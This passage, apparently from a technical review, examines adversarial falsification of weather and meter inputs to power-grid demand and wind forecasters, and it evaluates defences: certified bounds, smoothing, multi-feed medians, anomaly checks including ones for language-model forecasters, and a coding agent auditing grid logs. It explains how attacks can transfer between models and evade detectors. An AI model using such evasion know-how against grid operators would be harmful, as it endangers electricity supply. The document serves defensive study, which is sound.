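A single set of weights that must survive any combination of gaps becomes very cautious. In their linear model, the weights on all 24 measurements fell almost to zero, and the forecast relied on the weather and a constant. Stratigakos and Andrianesis therefore let the weights change with the gaps:

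forecast = (w + Dα) · x

Here α marks which inputs are missing, x has zeros in place of missing values, and D contains the corrections. If the plant's own latest reading is missing, for example, the model can put more weight on a neighbor's. The method also divides the possible combinations of gaps into groups and trains separate weights for each group. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, the first division depends on whether the plant's own latest reading is missing.

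In the hardest test, an available measurement had a 20% chance of going missing in each period, and a missing one had a 90% chance of staying missing. In the long run, each measurement would be missing two-thirds of the time. With no data missing, the linear model's normalized RMSE was 2.58% at 15 minutes ahead and 16.73% at four hours. With ten groups, the gaps added 5.56 percentage points to the 15-minute error but only 1.71 to the four-hour error, because the weather matters more further ahead. Using more groups cut the 15-minute error from 16.06% with one group to 7.51% with 20, but only to 7.43% with 100.

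Repeating the last known value, the usual industry practice, did best when gaps in the data lasted a single period, but the adaptive models did much better when gaps were long. These tests used random gaps rather than gaps chosen by an attacker.

This success does not carry over easily to falsified data. An operator can see which measurements are missing and switch to the matching weights, but a false value looks like a real one. A model that relies on the weather forecast when measurements are missing should also be more vulnerable to a false weather feed.

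### A state-space forecaster in 2026

State-space forecasters, a newer design, carry information forward in an internal state that they update with each reading. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, tested one called Spacetime on one customer's hourly electricity use. It predicts the next 12 hours from the past 84 and has a MAPE of 6.53% on clean data.

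Anand and Pappas model an attacker who can change readings by any amount that doesn't trigger an alarm. They trained one model against an attacker constrained by an autoencoder, which flags readings it cannot rebuild well, and another against an attacker constrained by a check on prediction errors. They trained a third against an attacker with a conventional limit on the size of the changes. They produced each model by refitting the ordinary one on attacked data, using batches of 1,000 examples, about 3% of the training data.

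| Training | Average error, clean | Average error, attacked | Total size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.2 | Not reported | – |
| Against the autoencoder | 46.4 | 224.9 | 634 |
| Against the error check | 46.2 | 107.9 | 236 |
| Against a size limit | 46.4 | 153.9 | 397 |

Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on clean data, perhaps by reducing overfitting. The table doesn't include the ordinary model's error under attack, so we can't tell how much protection the training gave. Anand and Pappas divide each error under attack by the size of the attack and conclude that training against the autoencoder gave about 10% more robustness than training against a size limit. But each model faced a different attack, and error may not grow in proportion to the attack's size.

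Their other datasets do include the missing comparison, though none is from energy. Adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 5% for road traffic in San Francisco, 16% for a river's flow and 3% for births in the United States. The river improvement came from better accuracy on clean data, where the error fell from 10.62 to 7.35. The attack added more error to the retrained model (2.75) than to the ordinary one (1.44).

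### What a certified bound guarantees

An attack experiment gives only a lower bound on how far a forecast can move. A certified bound approaches the worst case from the other side. It is a number B with a proof that

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ B for every perturbation δ within the limit.

The true worst-case error lies between the error caused by the strongest attack found and the guaranteed bound, so the bound is tight if those two values are close. If the attacker exceeds the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

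For a linear forecaster,

B = ε · Σ |wᵢ|

and this is exact, because an attacker can reach it. With the weights 40, −25 and 30 and a limit of 4 degrees, B is 380 MW. The standard linear load model, with its single temperature for each hour, is almost as easy: its worst case lies at one end of the permitted range or at a turning point of the temperature curve in between.

An operator can also calculate how large a temperature error a given reserve would cover. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) suggested using such bounds to decide how accurate a network's sensors must be. With 270 MW in reserve and no other errors to cover, the three-weight forecaster could tolerate temperatures falsified by up to 2.8 degrees, while a forecaster with weights of 15, 15 and 15 could tolerate up to 6 degrees.

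### Exact search and interval bounds

In a neural network, the sum of absolute weights no longer gives the bound, because the slopes change as units switch on and off. One alternative is the mixed-integer program that Xu and Teng use. They ran it on altered inputs as well as blocked ones, so it gives an exact bound for each hour's demand forecast, provided that l and u are valid.

Exact search is difficult for large networks. Their network has 70 hidden units, so it has up to 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) on-off patterns. The solver can rule out most of these quickly, but the number doubles with every added unit. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which concerns networks that choose generator settings, notes that exact methods usually work only for moderately sized networks that are already trained. The German wind model has 42,500 inputs and a much deeper network, so searching it exactly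 looks far from feasible.

Interval bounds are much faster. They start with the lowest and highest value of each input and carry those ranges through the network one layer at a time. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, one multiplies positive weights by the upper ends and negative weights by the lower ends. The results are always valid but can be very loose. Suppose two hidden units both output 10 + t, where t is a temperature change of up to one degree, and the forecast is 60 times the first minus 45 times the second. The true forecast is 150 + 15t, so it can move by 15 MW. Interval arithmetic gives

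highest: 60 × 11 − 45 × 9 = 255

lowest: 60 × 9 − 45 × 11 = 45

or 105 MW either way, seven times too much. It has lost track of the fact that both units depend on the same temperature. Each further layer can add to the exaggeration.

Xu and Teng calculate interval bounds for their demand forecaster only to supply l and u for the exact search, and they do not report how loose the bounds are. The CROWN family of methods accounts for the shared inputs by bounding each unit's output between straight lines. In the two-unit example, this would give exactly 15 MW.

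Power engineers have used these tools mostly outside forecasting. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) checked small networks that classify a grid's operating state as secure or insecure, and *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) applied certification to keeping a grid stable after a disturbance. Imgrund and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certifiably robust AI weather models were not yet available.

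### Limits on sensitivity

A modeler can also build the guarantee into the network. If L is the most that the forecast can change per unit of total perturbation, then

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Calculating the smallest valid L for a finished network is extremely hard in general, so modelers limit each layer and multiply the limits together, as *LiST* (2026) explains. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of such designs, which provide a certificate for the cost of a single ordinary run of the network.

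The product is also often loose. In the two-unit example, the first layer's limit is 1.41 and the second's is 75, so the product is 106 MW per degree instead of 15. Lowering the layer limits tightens the guarantee but can prevent the network from fitting the data, as *LiST* reports for classifiers.

The bound also depends on the number of inputs. If an attacker changes each wind speed by 0.5 m/s, ‖δ‖ is 1.4 m/s for a model with eight wind speeds and 103 m/s for the German model, which has 42,500. The bound could still be useful if L is small. It would be exact for a model that only multiplied the map's average wind speed by a constant.

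Anand and Pappas derive a related bound for a simplified version of their state-space forecaster, without its nonlinear parts. The 12 forecasts are then a matrix H times the 84 past readings, and a perturbation δ can move them by at most ‖δ‖ times the largest singular value of H, which is the most H can stretch any input. If the internal state tends to grow from step to step, the effect of a false reading can grow with it, and the bound can rise exponentially with the length of the history or the forecast. Their experiments on an artificial wave fit this prediction. They do not give the bound's value for the electricity forecaster, and it would not cover the full network.

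### Random smoothing

Randomized smoothing combines a network's forecasts for many noisy copies of the input. It needs only these forecasts, so it works with a network of any size. A small adversarial change to the input has little effect on the combined forecast because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs largely overlap.

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, proved a guarantee of this kind and tested smoothing on the DeepAR forecaster. On their electricity data, the attacker could make relative changes with a total size (Euclidean norm) of 0.4, or about 4% for each of 96 hourly readings if spread evenly. The table gives the total error as a share of total consumption when the attacker targets the first hour of the forecast.

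| Method | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 32.0% |
| Smoothing | 6.6% | 32.0% |
| Noisy training | 6.9% | 16.5% |
| Noisy training and smoothing | 6.5% | 16.1% |

Smoothing alone did not reduce the error under attack, while training on noisy data halved it. Noisy training probably helps for much the same reason as adversarial training. In a linear model, it adds a penalty on the squares of the weights, so it too would lead to weights of 15, 15 and 15 rather than 40, −25 and 30. Only the smoothed forecasts come with a guarantee, however, and Yoon and colleagues report no numerical value for it on the electricity data. Their exchange-rate, traffic and general business datasets are not from energy.

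The guarantees from smoothing are weak for forecasts. A result that Yoon and colleagues use in their proof implies that if a forecast always lies between zero and full capacity, smoothing with noise of size σ limits its movement to

0.4 × capacity × ‖δ‖ / σ

With noise of 2 m/s, the formula allows the forecast of a wind farm model with eight wind speeds to move by up to 28% of capacity when each speed is altered by at most 0.5 m/s. The attack by Heinrich and colleagues raised their farm models' error by only 2.4 points. Lowering the allowed movement to 10% would take noise of 5.6 m/s, which would obscure most of the information in the wind forecast. The formula gives no useful guarantee for the national model, which has 42,500 inputs, because with noise of 2 m/s it allows a movement of more than 20 times total capacity.

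Liu and colleagues' certificate has a similar problem. For d series forecast together, it limits the change in any forecast probability to √d · ‖δ‖ / σ. A probability can never change by more than 1, so with ten series the certificate guarantees nothing once ‖δ‖ exceeds 0.32σ. If the noise level σ is 10% of each reading, changing 100 readings by a third of a percent each exceeds that threshold.

### Why the bound cannot be zero

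A model that forecast 9,000 MW for every hour of the year would have a certified bound of zero, because altered inputs could not change its output, but it would be useless. The conservative wind model of Stratigakos and Andrianesis partly behaved this way when it stopped relying on its measurements.

The trade-off has a simple form. Suppose two days differ only in temperature, true demand differs by J between them, and the forecast can differ by no more than B. If B is smaller than J, the forecast must be wrong by at least

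(J − B) / 2

on one of the two days, because the forecasts are too close together to match both.

PJM's winter demand changes by roughly 1 GW per degree Fahrenheit. If that rate held over a wide range, demand on two mornings 20 degrees apart would differ by 20 GW. A forecasting model that did not use temperature would be wrong by at least 10 GW on one of those mornings, about as much as PJM's overestimate on January 27. A model limited to half the real response to temperature would still be wrong by at least 5 GW on one of them.

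The best bound therefore limits the forecast's change to what would be justified if the change in input were real. Under that bound, a false temperature change of 4°F in PJM could still shift the forecast by about 4 GW, nearly all of a 3% reserve on a 140 GW winter peak.

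## Tests of multiple weather sources, input checks and operator review

A forecasting model cannot protect a grid from a believable false temperature, because it has to respond when the same temperature is real. Detecting the false data requires something outside the model, such as a second weather service, an automatic check or a person.

### Three temperatures, one of them false

Suppose three weather services forecast 30, 31 and 32 degrees for the same hour, and an attacker changes the last value to 38. The mean rises from 31 to 33, but the median stays at 31. No other false value could move the median by more than one degree, because the median of three numbers always lies between the two unaltered ones, here 30 and 31.

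This protection fails if the second and third services take their forecasts from the same upstream source. Raising that source by 6 degrees produces 30, 37 and 38, with a median of 37. The unaltered forecast of 30 is now the outlier, so a forecaster who discards outliers will discard the only correct value. Buying more feeds doesn't solve the problem, because the median of nine feeds still follows a single source if five of them share it. Three feeds from three separate sources can withstand the loss of any one.

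Even when three weather feeds are independent, an attacker who controls one can set the median anywhere between the other two. If those differ by 4 degrees, the attacker has a 4-degree range and can choose a different point in it for every hour. Chen and colleagues moved a Swiss demand forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours by changing temperatures by at most 1°F, so taking a median does not make a fragile model safe.

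An operator can also set an alarm that goes off when two feeds differ by too much. Suppose the difference between two unaltered feeds averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2°F. An alarm set at 6°F would go off for about 0.3% of unaltered values, but it would miss 84% of values that an attacker had raised by 4°F. Lowering the threshold to 4°F would catch half of the raised values and flag nearly 5% of unaltered ones.

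The attack experiments do not count how many commercial feeds rest on the same few weather models. An operator could ask its suppliers, or estimate the overlap from past errors. If n feeds have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent feeds would. With a correlation of 0.8, three feeds are worth 1.15 independent ones and ten are worth only 1.22. A high correlation doesn't prove that the feeds share a model, since an unusual storm can surprise several models at once. Nor do separate models guarantee independence, because they may start from the same satellite data. Tampering at that stage could also escape notice: the statistical test that Imgrund and colleagues tried missed nearly all of their tiny changes to GenCast's starting data.

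### Combining several forecasting models

Models that use the same weather data will all receive the same false temperature. Averaging their forecasts may remove some of their overreaction to it, but can't remove the change in the forecast that would be correct if the temperature were real.

Averaging forecasts helps against an attack when the models have different quirks. The forecaster with weights of 40, −25 and 30 MW per degree and a second with weights of −10, 50 and 5 both respond to uniform warming by 45 MW per degree. Their odd weights cancel out, so their average has weights of 15, 12.5 and 17.5. An attacker who can change each temperature by at most one degree can move that average by at most 45 MW, compared with 95 MW for the first model alone. But if the second model's weights were 38, −20 and 27, the attack designed for the first would move the average by 90 MW.

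Attacks designed for one forecaster often work on others, which suggests that their quirks may overlap. In the Swiss experiments, false temperatures calculated from a substitute model also misled the real one. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) forecast one household's hourly electricity use with a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU, a recurrent design similar to the LSTM. Single-step attacks on each network raised its RMSE by 11% to 20%, and multi-step attacks raised it by 22% to 26%. Perturbations built for one design also misled the others.

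An attack may also transfer between models because they all respond correctly to the altered input. If an attacker raises the recorded consumption, every sound forecasting model will raise its forecast. Mode and Hoque did not compare their attacks with a uniform change of the same size, so their results don't show whether the attacks transferred for this reason or because the models share quirks.

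A forecaster that runs every hour rereads most of its past data each time, which further constrains an attacker. Most attacks calculate a new perturbation for each forecast, so the reading for 3 p.m. might be 2% too high in one run and 2% too low in the next. A single false record could not produce both. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) requires one false value per time stamp and chooses it by adding up the gradients from every forecast that uses it. In tests with four recent forecasting models, these perturbations transferred better to other models than those of older methods, even when the older methods could use different values for the same time stamp. This may be because adding up many gradients averages away features peculiar to one model.

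An operator could use this constraint by storing each meter reading when it first arrives and investigating any that later change. This check works less well for weather forecasts, because even an uncompromised service revises its forecast of tomorrow's 3 p.m. temperature with every update.

There is direct evidence that combining models helps with ordinary sensor faults. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) simulated eight kinds of fault, including drift, noise, stuck readings and gaps, on four datasets. Of the seven protective methods they tried, combining networks reduced error most consistently, but the gain was small. On data from one wind turbine, it lowered the mean squared error under the worst fault by 0.016. For comparison, repeating the last power reading as the forecast gave an error of 0.514.

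No method in the benchmark helped on every forecasting task. Adversarial training made forecasts of turbine output and air quality less sensitive to faults but made forecasts of road traffic more sensitive. Accuracy on clean data was also a poor guide to accuracy under faults. Two networks slightly outperformed a GRU on clean turbine data, but the GRU had the lowest error under faults. Windmann and colleagues deliberately left adversarial attacks out of the scoring, so a good result shows resistance only to broken sensors.

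### Checking temperatures against demand

Operators can check weather data against electricity demand, which depends on temperature and is measured by different instruments. *A Load-Based Temperature Prediction Model for Anomaly Detection* (Sobhani, 2017) reversed the usual forecasting model and estimated each hour's temperature from the calendar and the recorded load. The best version was off by about 2.4°F on average. The check flags a temperature reading when it differs from the estimate by much more than the average.

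Sobhani tested the check by raising a random share of two years' hourly temperatures by a fixed percentage. When 10% of the readings were raised by 5%, or 3°F on a 60°F day, the check missed 80% of the false readings. It also flagged about 6% of the genuine ones, so someone reviewing hourly data would have more than one false alarm to examine each day. With increases of 40%, or 24°F on the same day, it missed only 4% of the false readings. A 3°F change is hard to catch because it is barely larger than the method's average error.

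Removing the flagged readings before fitting a load model helped most when the corruption was severe. In the worst case, with 40% of the temperatures raised by 40%, it cut the forecast error from 10.6% to 8.2%. In the mildest case, the error fell from 6.07% to 6.06%. Sobhani also tried the method on New England's data without adding any errors. Forecasts improved for 32 of 56 pairings of a load zone with a weather station, not much better than chance.

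The check needs the load for the three hours before and after the time of each temperature value. It can therefore clean past weather data, but it can't test tomorrow's weather forecast before the operator commits any plants.

### Long runs of false demand readings

A single false meter reading stands out from its neighbors, but readings in the middle of a long run of false ones can look normal. If true demand is 100 MW throughout and an attacker raises three consecutive hourly readings to 120 MW, the first and last false readings each differ by 20 MW from the true reading beside them, while the middle one matches both its neighbors.

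The hybrid method that Yue and colleagues published in 2019 repeatedly looks for anomalies and replaces those it finds with forecast values, working inward from the edges of a run of false values. Once it has replaced the first 120 with 100, the next 120 is at an edge and easier to catch. Yue (2018), in *Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)*, reported results for the method from 500 simulations of preset attack patterns.

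| Attack size | Missed, single pass | Missed, repeated passes | False alarms, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 67.1% | 62.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 42.5% | 30.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 19.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15.7% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

Repeating the search greatly improved detection of large changes but did little for small ones. Yue's slides do not define the units. If the sizes of the changes are shares of demand, the method missed most false readings that were less than 10% off. Even a forecast 3% too low can use up a 3% reserve. If the false-alarm rates are shares of hourly readings, the lowest rate would mean a false alarm every other day for each series.

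### A check for language-model forecasters

The 2025 check by Ma and colleagues compares forecasts from thinned-out copies of the same history. In their main tests on three forecasting models and three datasets, it missed 0% to 8.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0% to 7.2% of clean inputs.

Each test contained only about 65 to 135 attacked inputs, so the rates are uncertain. One miss in 100, for example, is compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%. The operator can also adjust the threshold to trade missed attacks for false alarms, or the reverse. On transformer data, a stricter threshold cut missed attacks from 8.7% to 2.9% but raised false alarms from 1.9% to 5.8%.

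How the check compares forecasts may matter more than the threshold. Ma and colleagues mostly used correlation, which does not show whether one forecast is consistently higher than another. In one test on Illinois demand, correlation missed 6.8% of attacks, while two distance measures missed 1% and raised no false alarms.

About 30% of the undetected attacks examined did no measurable harm, but others were serious. One attack on the Illinois data tripled the forecast's average error, from 0.41 to 1.25 in scaled units, so large errors can get through even when the miss rate is low.

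### Detection, repair and audit

In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) also try to keep the forecast running after an alarm. In their system, six small models each examine different evidence. Some of this evidence comes from hiding the latest readings, forecasting them from earlier ones and measuring the error. A coordinating model combines the six outputs and accepts or rejects the input. The researchers train all seven models together on labeled examples of clean and attacked data.

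The detector was usually accurate on data from PJM, Romania and individual customers. Its best version had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00 in every test, while other versions scored as low as 0.78. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Half of the test inputs were attacked, so a detector that flagged every input would have scored 0.67. The commercial TimeGPT service's anomaly detector never scored above 0.32, but it is designed to find unusual observations, not this kind of attack.

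Training the models to cooperate added little. In a comparison of ways to combine the evidence, the full system scored 0.965 and an ordinary neural network scored 0.951.

In practice, most of the system's alarms would probably be false, because attacks would be rare. In that comparison, the system caught 96.2% of attacks and flagged 2.2% of clean inputs. If one input in 1,000 were attacked, 100,000 inputs would produce about 96 correct alarms and 2,200 false ones, so about one alarm in 24 would be real.

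After an alarm, the repair program separates the readings into a slow trend and faster fluctuations. It then shrinks the fluctuations, using a similar clean period from the same customer's history as a guide. On the PJM data, under a query-only attack, the repair reduced the forecast's deviation from the clean forecast by 50% for TimeLLM but by only 10% for TimesFM.

The repaired data were still poor. Shi and colleagues divide the squared error by the variation in the series, so replacing every reading with the average of the true ones would score 1. The attacked PJM readings scored 2.42 and the repaired ones 1.58, which is still worse than using that average. These scores are themselves averages, and a few periods of nearly constant demand could have inflated them. If they did not, the attacks made large changes to the readings, and the high detection scores are little evidence that smaller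 changes would be detected.

Repair was also least effective when conditions were unusual. During rare events, it removed 29% of the input error instead of the usual 62%, and made the forecast noticeably worse in 9.7% of cases instead of 2.1%. The system attempted a repair in only 55% of rare-event cases because it often lacked a similar day to use as a guide. In the other cases, it used a simple forecast that repeats recent demand, which could be badly wrong when a storm is about to change demand.

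Shi and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, audit logs from a simulated power grid. Given a list of possible attack types and some worked examples, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts in 30 days. Simpler rules found 11 attacks and raised eight false alerts. The agent had to cite matching log entries for every alert, which prevented it from inventing evidence but didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

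Most of these attacks involved false commands or disrupted communications, which have little to do with forecasts. The attacks most like a falsified input altered measurements to mislead the control center, and the agent found only two of those four cases. The audit test is therefore weak evidence that the agent could spot a false weather feed.

### An attacker who knows about the check

None of these tests on energy data used an attack optimized to get past the check. Yue's simulations used preset attack patterns. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker could not predict how the operator would thin out the data, but their supposedly adaptive attack only changed fewer readings. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the detector works but not its settings, yet they tested two standard attacks that don't use this knowledge.

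Secret settings offer some protection, but an attacker could look for a perturbation that works against many possible settings. The 2026 wind attack by Liang and colleagues already caused less forecast error than it could have, in order to look more normal to a detector. Detection rates measured on attacks that ignore the check therefore probably overstate how often it would catch a determined attacker.

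Chao and colleagues note that most attacks on demand forecasters alter the weather inputs, but Yue, Ma, Shi and their colleagues tested their checks on demand records or other power-system measurements. The tool in Yue's slides was also designed to accept independent weather data, but the slides give no results for comparisons with that data.

### What people would notice

Researchers who study attacks often assume that people will overlook small changes, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Kortmann and Cramer tested this on operators. Shi and colleagues instead rely on a person to validate the audit agent's reports, but they do not measure how well people do this.

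New England's three weather services together supply almost 15,000 numbers for a single day, too many to check by eye, so a reviewer has to rely on summaries, charts and the resulting forecast. If the temperatures look ordinary but the demand forecast is 7.5% too low, the reviewer might notice the problem by comparing the day with similar past days. But if the attacker has made the day look warmer, the temperatures and the demand forecast will agree, and only another weather source could reveal the error.

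California's manual adjustments, which at times exceeded 2,500 MW, show that operators can respond to large problems on the day itself, but not whether anyone would question a 2% error in a day-ahead forecast. Frequent false alarms could make reviewers less likely to question one, because someone who had already dismissed 23 false alarms might well dismiss a correct warning too.

An experiment could answer many of these questions without touching a live grid. Researchers could give working forecasters archived weather feeds from ordinary days, a few of them secretly altered, and ask which forecasts they would approve. The alterations could include both adversarial patterns and uniform shifts, and only half the participants would see data from a second weather service. The researchers would also have to report how often participants questioned unaltered data, because a forecaster could catch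 every attack by distrusting every feed, but would then never publish a forecast.
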